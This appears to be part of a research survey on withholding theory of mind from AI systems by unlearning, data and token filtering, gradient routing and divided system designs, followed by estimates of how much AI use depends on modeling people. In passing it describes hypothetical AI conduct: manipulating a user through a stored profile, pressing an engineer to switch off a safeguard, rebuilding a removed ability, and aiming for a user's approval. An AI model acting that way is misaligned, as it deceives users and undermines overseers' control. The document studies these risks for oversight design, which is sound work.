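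Researchers using finer tools can also delete the wrong thing. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into many *features*, each of which ideally represents one recognizable thing. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that seemed to represent reasoning. Depending on the model and data, 45 to 90 percent of them became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. The study isn't about theory of mind, but a feature that seems to represent belief could likewise be responding to words such as "thinks". Deleting it might lower scores on familiar test stories but leave the ability to model minds intact elsewhere.

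The least studied question is whether a deletion would last. Nguyen has proposed making models unlearn selected theory-of-mind abilities. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Tsvilodub and colleagues trained their altered models further to see whether the scores recovered. Wu and colleagues left more than 99.99 percent of the parameters unchanged, along with most of what the models had learned about people from human writing, so the models would probably need little training to recover.

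Even a deletion that survived retraining might leave a way around it. A model that can still track objects could write down who was in the room each time something moved, much as Yi and colleagues' program did, and then answer questions about beliefs from its notes. Developers would have to either damage entity tracking, which programming depends on, or leave the model able to rebuild a minimal theory of mind. If the model kept its notes in plain text, overseers could at least read them.

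## Withholding mind-modeling through training data or system design

Deleting theory of mind from a trained model leaves behind most of what the model learned about people. Developers could instead keep a model from learning it by removing text about beliefs and desires from the training data. Researchers have filtered out biology and medicine this way with some success, but apparently nobody has tried it with theory of mind, which is much more widespread in human writing. Developers could also use an ordinary model but design the system so that the part doing the work receives as little information as possible about the user.

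### Filtering out a topic

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered training data to keep language models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning about biological threats. Another language model listed telltale terms from about 24,000 scientific documents, and the researchers flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of those in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a milder filter passed the flagged documents to a second program, which kept the harmless ones.

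The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to rate each possible answer separately. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. Choosing what to remove took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, though a developer has to train a new model from scratch.

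The effect of filtering also lasted longer than that of suppressing the knowledge afterward. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training on the topic. Ordinary training on unrelated text undid the suppression but didn't bring back what the filter had removed.

The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model without theory of mind might likewise predict where someone will search if given a page of instructions explaining that people look for things where they last saw them, especially if it could still track objects.

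### Filtering out words

Removing a whole document discards useful text if only a sentence or two is about the unwanted topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, trying to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. One of their documents, about growing vegetables in water, mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A token filter can hide a medical phrase and leave the rest of the article, which a document filter would have to keep or drop whole.

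A small classifier labels the medical tokens. It needs the surrounding text because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. Developers can then hide the medical tokens from the model, or keep them as context without training the model to predict them.

The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With the medical tokens hidden, it predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects hardly changed.

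In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found more damage to biology. They compared both kinds of filtering with a method that filters documents and also periodically makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed text during training. The table shows how much each method raised the error of a model with about a billion parameters, compared with no filtering. A higher number means the model gave the right answers less probability.

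| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove medical documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Remove medical tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Remove documents and suppress | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

With either kind of filtering, the error in biology rose about a third as much as the error in medicine. Suppression harmed performance in medicine more than token filtering did but harmed biology less, and it made medicine much harder to relearn. A filter for beliefs and desires would presumably also damage closely related abilities, such as pragmatics, and losing those would harm a coding assistant more than losing some biology.

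### Steering knowledge into removable parts

Filtering depends on accurate labels, because the model learns from any unwanted text that the filter misses. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to reduce this problem by controlling where in the network a model stores what it learns. During training, a program calculates gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error on the current text.

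Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) on biology in the English Wikipedia:

1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.
2. When the model read an article labeled as biology, only the reserved parameters changed.
3. On a tenth of the other text, they switched the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
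4. The remaining text trained the whole network in the normal way.
5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

In the simplest form of training, the change in the second step is

(Δθ<sub>general</sub>, Δθ<sub>biology</sub>) = (0, −η ∂ℓ/∂θ<sub>biology</sub>),

where ℓ is the model's error on the article and η sets the size of the change. Normally the first entry would not be zero, and the whole network would learn some biology.

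The model had 254 million parameters, and biology made up 3.7 percent of its training text. At any given level of general performance, it was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. It also kept more knowledge of those three subjects than the model trained with that stricter filter. It learned more slowly, as if it had lost about 5 percent of its computing power. But Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, and the models were tiny by current standards.

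In another test, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they zeroed the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens. Once those parameters had begun to specialize in Spanish, the unlabeled Spanish mostly changed them too. This could help with removing theory of mind, where labels would certainly be incomplete, though beliefs are harder to separate from the rest of a story than Spanish is from English.

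In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a network a separate module for each of several subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. A developer can switch each module on or off for different users. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and it didn't require training a new model for every combination of subjects. If reasoning about minds could have its own module, a company could switch it on for tutoring and off for coding.

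Their experiments with children's stories show why that may be difficult. Each story had a theme, such as aliens or deadlines. A model trained without the deadline stories still predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did after 65 percent of its training. Switching off a module for deadlines lowered that figure only to 61 percent. Deadline stories presumably share most of their language and plots with other stories, so the model had learned much of what it needed from those. Roland and colleagues warn that perhaps no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap a great deal.

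### Beliefs are harder to find than biology

Words such as "pathogen" make biology articles fairly easy to recognize, but beliefs and desires appear throughout novels, news reports, advice columns and chats. They even appear in code, such as in a comment warning that other programmers may assume a list is sorted.

Suppose a filter followed O'Brien and colleagues' rule and flagged every document with at least two words such as "think", "want" or "know". If these words occur independently and a document contains λ of them on average, the share of documents flagged is

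1 − (1 + λ)*e*<sup>−λ</sup>.

The table applies this formula to documents of 500 words, using invented rates.

| How common the words are | Documents flagged |
|---|---|
| One in 1,000 words | 9% |
| One in 250 words | 59% |
| One in 100 words | 96% |

A filter for mental-state words would flag about as few documents as the biology filter did only if those words were as rare as one word in a thousand. Two of the six words in "Let me know what you think" are mental-state words. Such words cluster in fiction and dialogue, so at the same average rate, a filter would flag fewer documents than the formula predicts. But it would remove a lot of conversation, which an assistant needs to learn from.

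A token filter would remove less text, but often the wrong text. It might remove "Let me know", which teaches a model almost nothing about minds, and miss "Jill opened the drawer, found it empty and called her brother", which implies a false belief without any mental-state word. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar problem with medicine, because their classifier looks for medical knowledge and may miss text that improves medical ability in less obvious ways. They also note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from short quotations in English documents. Similarly, a few scattered passages about beliefs might teach a model more than their number suggests.

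Removing verbs like "thinks" from training data could also change test scores without removing the ability. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 openly available models stories in which someone moves an object, with or without the owner seeing. Fourteen models responded differently depending on whether the owner had seen the move. But both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence said where the owner "thinks" the object is than when it said where the owner looks. A model trained without "thinks" would lack this hint, so it might do worse on false-belief questions and better on true-belief ones, even if it was just as good at working out who had seen what.

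A filter could instead look for stories that make sense only to a reader who follows the characters' beliefs. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), which describes a program that generates stories while recording each character's mental states, suggests that such stories are especially instructive. Improving models' theory of mind through further training required stories that depended on it, and stories that only required keeping track of a changing situation weren't enough. A developer might therefore be able to filter out the first kind and still keep the material that teaches entity tracking, which programming depends on. But the models in these experiments had already learned from ordinary human writing, so the result doesn't show which stories a new model would learn from.

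### The missing experiment

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) proposes training language models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", then testing their theory of mind. Psychologists have linked children's exposure to such words with their understanding of minds. Nobody seems to have published a completed version of the experiment, and the studies that filtered biology and medicine out of training data didn't test theory of mind.

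Systems trained only on mathematics or code can't easily fill this gap. AlphaGeometry's language model would fail a test about Jill and her toy, but only because it never learned English. In a fairer test, researchers would teach a model a small vocabulary in an artificial world where objects move but nobody wants or believes anything. They could then add characters and see how much the model had to learn before it could predict where the characters would look.

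*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) provides some evidence on how ordinary models learn to model minds, based on tests at successive stages of training. The two larger versions of OLMo 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, improved on false-belief stories only late in the main stage of training. Pythia models of roughly similar size, trained on about a tenth as much text, did no better than chance throughout. Models generally learned to report simple facts, such as who moved an object, earlier than they improved on false-belief stories.

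A developer could in principle stop training before the ability appears, but the model would also miss everything else it would have learned later. Theory of mind may appear late because it draws on a lot of varied text, which would make it hard to filter out. Or it may appear late because a model needs long training before it can learn from a fairly small number of instructive stories, which would make filtering more promising. A filtering experiment would need a control that removes the same amount of other text, because Rivière and colleagues' results suggest that having less text can lower scores by itself.

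### What a filtered model might fail to recognize

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can keep a model from learning precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not broad tendencies such as writing toxic text. In earlier studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic or harmful material were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because they had not learned to recognize such material. Theory of mind is a skill rather than a tendency, but models also learn it from much more than a small share of documents. A model that had read nothing about deceit might also fail to notice that a user was deceiving it.

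Rathi and Radford found more encouraging results, at least for medicine. They trained models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had learned with the medical tokens hidden refused about twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. It apparently learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. But filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another.

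If the same were true of theory of mind, developers could train a filtered model to refuse any request that involves understanding people, but the model would struggle to help teachers while refusing swindlers. Garrabrant expected overseers to have the same difficulty.

### Following one request through a divided system

Developers can also limit what information reaches each part of a system without changing the model's general knowledge. Suppose a company builds a coding assistant with an *interface*, which talks to users and keeps profiles of them, and a *solver*, which turns formal specifications into code without seeing any conversation. A receptionist at a dental practice writes, "Stop people booking two slots and only turning up to one."

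1. The interface looks at the receptionist's profile and earlier messages. It works out that patients on a course of treatment should still be able to book several visits. Information about people enters the system here on purpose.
2. The interface writes a rule that no patient may hold more than one future appointment without a treatment plan on file, and adds tests with invented bookings. From the rule, a solver could work out that some patients take more slots than they need and that someone minds.
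3. The solver gets the existing booking program. A comment explains that one dentist hates early starts, and a field called "missed_visits" counts how often patients failed to turn up. The company can strip the comments and rename the fields, but this makes the code harder to understand.
4. The solver changes the code, and another program runs the tests. The results depend on what the code does, so they reveal little about the receptionist beyond what was already in the specification.
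5. The receptionist tries the new page and wants it to look friendlier. The solver produces four versions, and she picks one. Her choice can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of information about her taste. Twenty such choices can carry up to 40 bits, enough to single out one possibility among about a trillion.
6. The interface explains the finished page to her. It knows what worries her and could use this knowledge to talk her into accepting a bad one.

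The information that leaks through the receptionist's choices matters most for safety, because a solver that learns what she approves of can start to aim for her approval. The company can use a fresh copy of the solver each time, so that no copy sees more than one choice. Her choices will still shape the final page, but this is the weaker pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

How much the other leaks matter depends on the solver's training data. A solver trained only on formal material could infer little from a field called "missed_visits". An ordinary language model has been trained on text about patients, receptionists and missed appointments, and a single field name can be enough for it to use what it learned. Such a model can still draw on general knowledge of people even when the division hides this receptionist's particular habits.

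### What each restriction would prevent

A solver that sees only a specification will find it hard to flatter the user, and flattery can't get bad code past a test. This suits work that comes with its own checks, such as translating Bun or proving that a library can't crash. It doesn't protect against a bad specification. If the interface omits patients on a course of treatment from the specification, the solver will lock them out. An agent that handled the whole job might have caught the mistake, but the solver can't because it never saw the conversation.

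Putting the user model in a separate component lets overseers record what it sends to the solver, limit the length of its messages, or switch it off when the specification is complete. ToM-SWE's results suggest that this separation doesn't have to make a system less useful, though its coding agent also talks to the user and can form its own impressions of them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for biology, in which a company leaves sensitive knowledge out of a model and connects the model to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users.

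The separate component would also hold the user's profile and the ability to interpret it, which is everything the system needs for manipulation. Overseers would have to watch the component closely, particularly if it writes the explanations users read. The company could reduce this danger by having a simple program report the test results in fixed wording, but the receptionist might not understand them.

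Withholding personal history protects privacy and makes gradual manipulation harder. An AI system trying to get an engineer to switch off a safeguard would have to start over in each conversation, without knowing which arguments had already failed. But the system would still have general knowledge of people, and it could learn about the user from the conversation itself. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, personal information added so little persuasive effect that a persuader without it would keep nearly all of its influence.

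A stricter option is to allow only simple learner models, such as Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which records nothing about a pupil's fears or loyalties. But the restriction works only if the rest of the tutor is equally simple. If a language model writes the explanations, it can build a separate model of the pupil from what the pupil types.

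## What share of AI use falls in each kind of task

Giving up theory of mind would make AI less useful if people mostly used it for work that depends on modeling minds. In data on ChatGPT's individual users, conversations that clearly center on a particular person or character make up about 2 percent of messages. Including every use in which a detailed model of someone might matter, mainly writing and advice, raises the total to about 54 percent. A rough middle estimate is 18 percent. Business use differs because agents that write code and operate software now produce much of the output.

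### What people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists, covers individual accounts. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, reports that practical guidance made up 28.3 percent of messages, writing 28.1 percent, and seeking information 21.3 percent. Tutoring, which the study counts as practical guidance, made up about 10 percent of all messages. Programming made up 4.2 percent, relationships and personal reflection 1.9 percent, and games or role-play 0.4 percent, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

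A language model classified the messages, so no researcher had to read them. Following instructions that OpenAI has published, it assigned a user's latest message to one of 24 topics, taking earlier messages into account. The researchers then merged these topics into seven groups. Under separate instructions, the model also judged whether the message was probably part of someone's job, and whether the user was asking for information, requesting a piece of work or just expressing something.

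These topics describe what the user requested, not what the system had to understand. A reminder to a plumber and an apology to an estranged sister would both count as personal writing. Arguments and summaries fall under the same topic, so the data don't show how much use is persuasion. Neither negotiation nor science has its own topic. A question about a chemical reaction could count as information, tutoring or calculation.

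The study's figures are more than a year old, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and seeking information are still the leading uses. The fastest-growing use is making, finding and analyzing images and other media, which accounts for 7.8 percent of messages.

### Sorting the uses

None of these studies groups uses by how much they depend on modeling people. The grouping below is original and rests on judgment, so the table gives a low version, which assumes as little mind-modeling as seems plausible, and a high version, which assumes as much as seems plausible. A use is "checkable" if someone could check the result without consulting a person, "light" if a little inference about the user is enough, and "detailed" if a detailed model of someone is central.

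| Use | Share of messages | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4.2% | Checkable | Light |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | Checkable | Light |
| Translation | 4.5% | Light | Light |
| Editing the user's text | 10.6% | Light | Detailed |
| Other writing | 13.0% | Light | Detailed |
| Tutoring | 10% | Light | Detailed |
| Other practical guidance | 18.3% | Light | Detailed |
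| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Detailed | Detailed |
| Games and role-play | 0.4% | Detailed | Detailed |
| Everything else | 15.8% | Not sorted | Not sorted |

The last row mixes calculation and data analysis with images, greetings and unclear messages, so it doesn't fit any one group. Adding up the rest gives these totals:

| Group | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable without a person | 26% | 0% |
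| Light inference is enough | 56% | 30% |
| Detailed modeling is central | 2% | 54% |
| Not sorted | 16% | 16% |

The low version classifies programming as checkable because a test can show whether code works. The high version classifies it as requiring light inference because people who ask a chatbot for code often describe what they want loosely and supply no tests. Similarly, a reference book can confirm who became president after Lincoln, but the most useful answer about mortgage rates may depend on why the user is asking.

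The detailed group is about 52 points larger in the high version than in the low one, and the whole difference comes from writing and practical guidance. Editing and other writing add 23.6 points. The study would count as editing both correcting the grammar in a lab report, which requires almost no knowledge of anyone, and softening a letter to a friend who feels betrayed, which depends on how that friend will take it. Practical guidance other than tutoring, which ranges from how to unclog a drain to whether to leave a job, adds 18.3 points. Tutoring adds another 10. Trials of AI tutors suggest that much of the benefit of tutoring comes from good explanations and exercises, but diagnosing a pupil's misconceptions may still matter.

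The true figure for detailed modeling is probably well inside this range. Suppose it is central to half of the other writing, half of the tutoring, a quarter of the other guidance and none of the editing. Together with relationships and role-play, that comes to

6.5 + 5 + 4.6 + 2.3 = 18.4 percent.

These fractions are guesses. Including a quarter of the editing would raise the total to 21 percent. A better estimate would require people to review a sample of real messages and judge how much each answer depended on understanding someone.

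### Use at work

Individual ChatGPT accounts are a poor guide to business use, since only 27 percent of the usage in the 2025 study was for work. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that work accounts for 82 to 89 percent of the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant built into office software. They had a language model classify one randomly chosen prompt from each of about 175,000 conversations in February 2026. Seeking information and refining existing content accounted for almost 60 percent of prompts. In nearly a quarter of prompts, users asked Copilot to edit text, more than twice the share in the ChatGPT study. Estimates for office use therefore depend even more on whether editing requires a detailed model of the reader.

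*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations that use ChatGPT Enterprise. In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital work. Many users also asked for help with legal questions or market research, but these tasks made up a small share of messages. They therefore look more important when measured by users than by messages.

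The share of coding varies enormously from one set of data to another:

| Data | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT individual accounts, 2025 study | Messages about programming | 4.2% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations that mainly produce code or other technical work | About 17% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations about coding | 35% |
| OpenAI's agents at business customers, 2026 | Messages about coding or operating software and agents | Nearly 75% |

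The spring figure for Claude comes from Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which covers ordinary chats and Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A program sorted conversations by their main output. About a third produced conversational outputs, such as explanations and advice, and another third written work, such as reports and presentations. The coding share in February, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, was about twice the spring share. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, since a conversation about an error message could count as coding in the February data but as an explanation in the spring data.

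The Decoder also notes that coding is moving from Claude's chat service to its API, the interface through which other software uses the model. Chat data alone would therefore understate any growth in coding. API data have gaps too. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the platform OpenRouter, doesn't cover enterprise use or models that organizations run on their own computers.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the company's agent Codex produced 64 percent of business customers' output tokens by June 2026, and ChatGPT produced the rest. If coding and operating software take as many tokens per message as other agent work, they account for about 0.64 × 0.75, or 48 percent, of these customers' output tokens. That is more than ten times programming's share of individual ChatGPT messages, though one share is of tokens and the other is of messages.

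Much of this work should be easier to check than a personal letter, but users don't always specify it fully. Anthropic rated how many decisions users left to Claude and found that they left many more when asking for apps and websites than when asking for translations or calculations. Agents may also have to infer more about what the user wants, because they get fewer corrections. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a single user request.

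### Why use is not value

A small group of people can account for a large share of AI output. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that fewer than 1 percent of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5 percent of the output tokens. The average Codex user therefore generated at least 19 times as much text and code with Codex as the average active user generated with ChatGPT. Among business users, 17.3 percent had used Codex, which produced 63.3 percent of their output tokens.

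The amount of output is also a poor measure of value. A one-sentence warning about a drug interaction that saves a life is worth more than thousands of lines of an agent's code that nobody uses. In Anthropic's data, conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

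Even small changes in the assumed value of each message can change the estimate a lot. If every message in the ChatGPT data is worth the same, detailed modeling is central to about 18 percent of the value in the middle case. If programming messages are worth ten times as much as other messages, the figure falls to 13 percent. If messages that depend on detailed modeling are worth twice as much as the others, it rises to 31 percent.

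Spending is hard to divide by task because a subscription usually covers coding, writing and advice at a single price. Time saved is a more useful measure where researchers have recorded it by task. Johnston and colleagues describe a 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues in which workers got an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they did more work or different work. Email has a human reader, so not all of AI's measured benefit comes from work that a machine can check. The experiment doesn't show how much of the time saved came from understanding that reader.

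In an Anthropic survey, 86 percent of respondents said AI had made them faster, and 27 percent said it had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. These answers cover people's work as a whole and come from regular Claude users, who are likely to find AI more useful than most people do.

### Social skills in the wider economy

Current use may also understate how much work depends on understanding people, because workers may not use AI for that part of their jobs. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents often mentioned judgment and knowledge of context. Some, especially the most experienced, mentioned building trust and managing people.

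O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, provides a check that doesn't depend on AI use. It rates how much each occupation requires *social perceptiveness*, which means noticing how other people react and understanding why. This is close to applied theory of mind. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the economist David Deming, who also worked on the 2025 ChatGPT study, combined this rating with those for coordination, persuasion and negotiation. He found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labor force between 1980 and 2012. Jobs that required a lot of math but less social interaction shrank by 3.3 points over the same period.

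If the AI market came to resemble the labor market, the share of AI work that depends on modeling people could therefore be higher than it is in current use. But the ratings describe whole occupations, and a highly social job can include many tasks that aren't social. A nurse has to notice when a patient is frightened, but also has to calculate doses and keep records.

Some of the social skill in these jobs may also be necessary only because people divide the work among themselves. Deming argues that workers with better social skills can trade tasks more easily, which lets each of them specialize. An AI system that did a whole project alone would have fewer colleagues to understand, but it would still have to deal with customers, patients and pupils.
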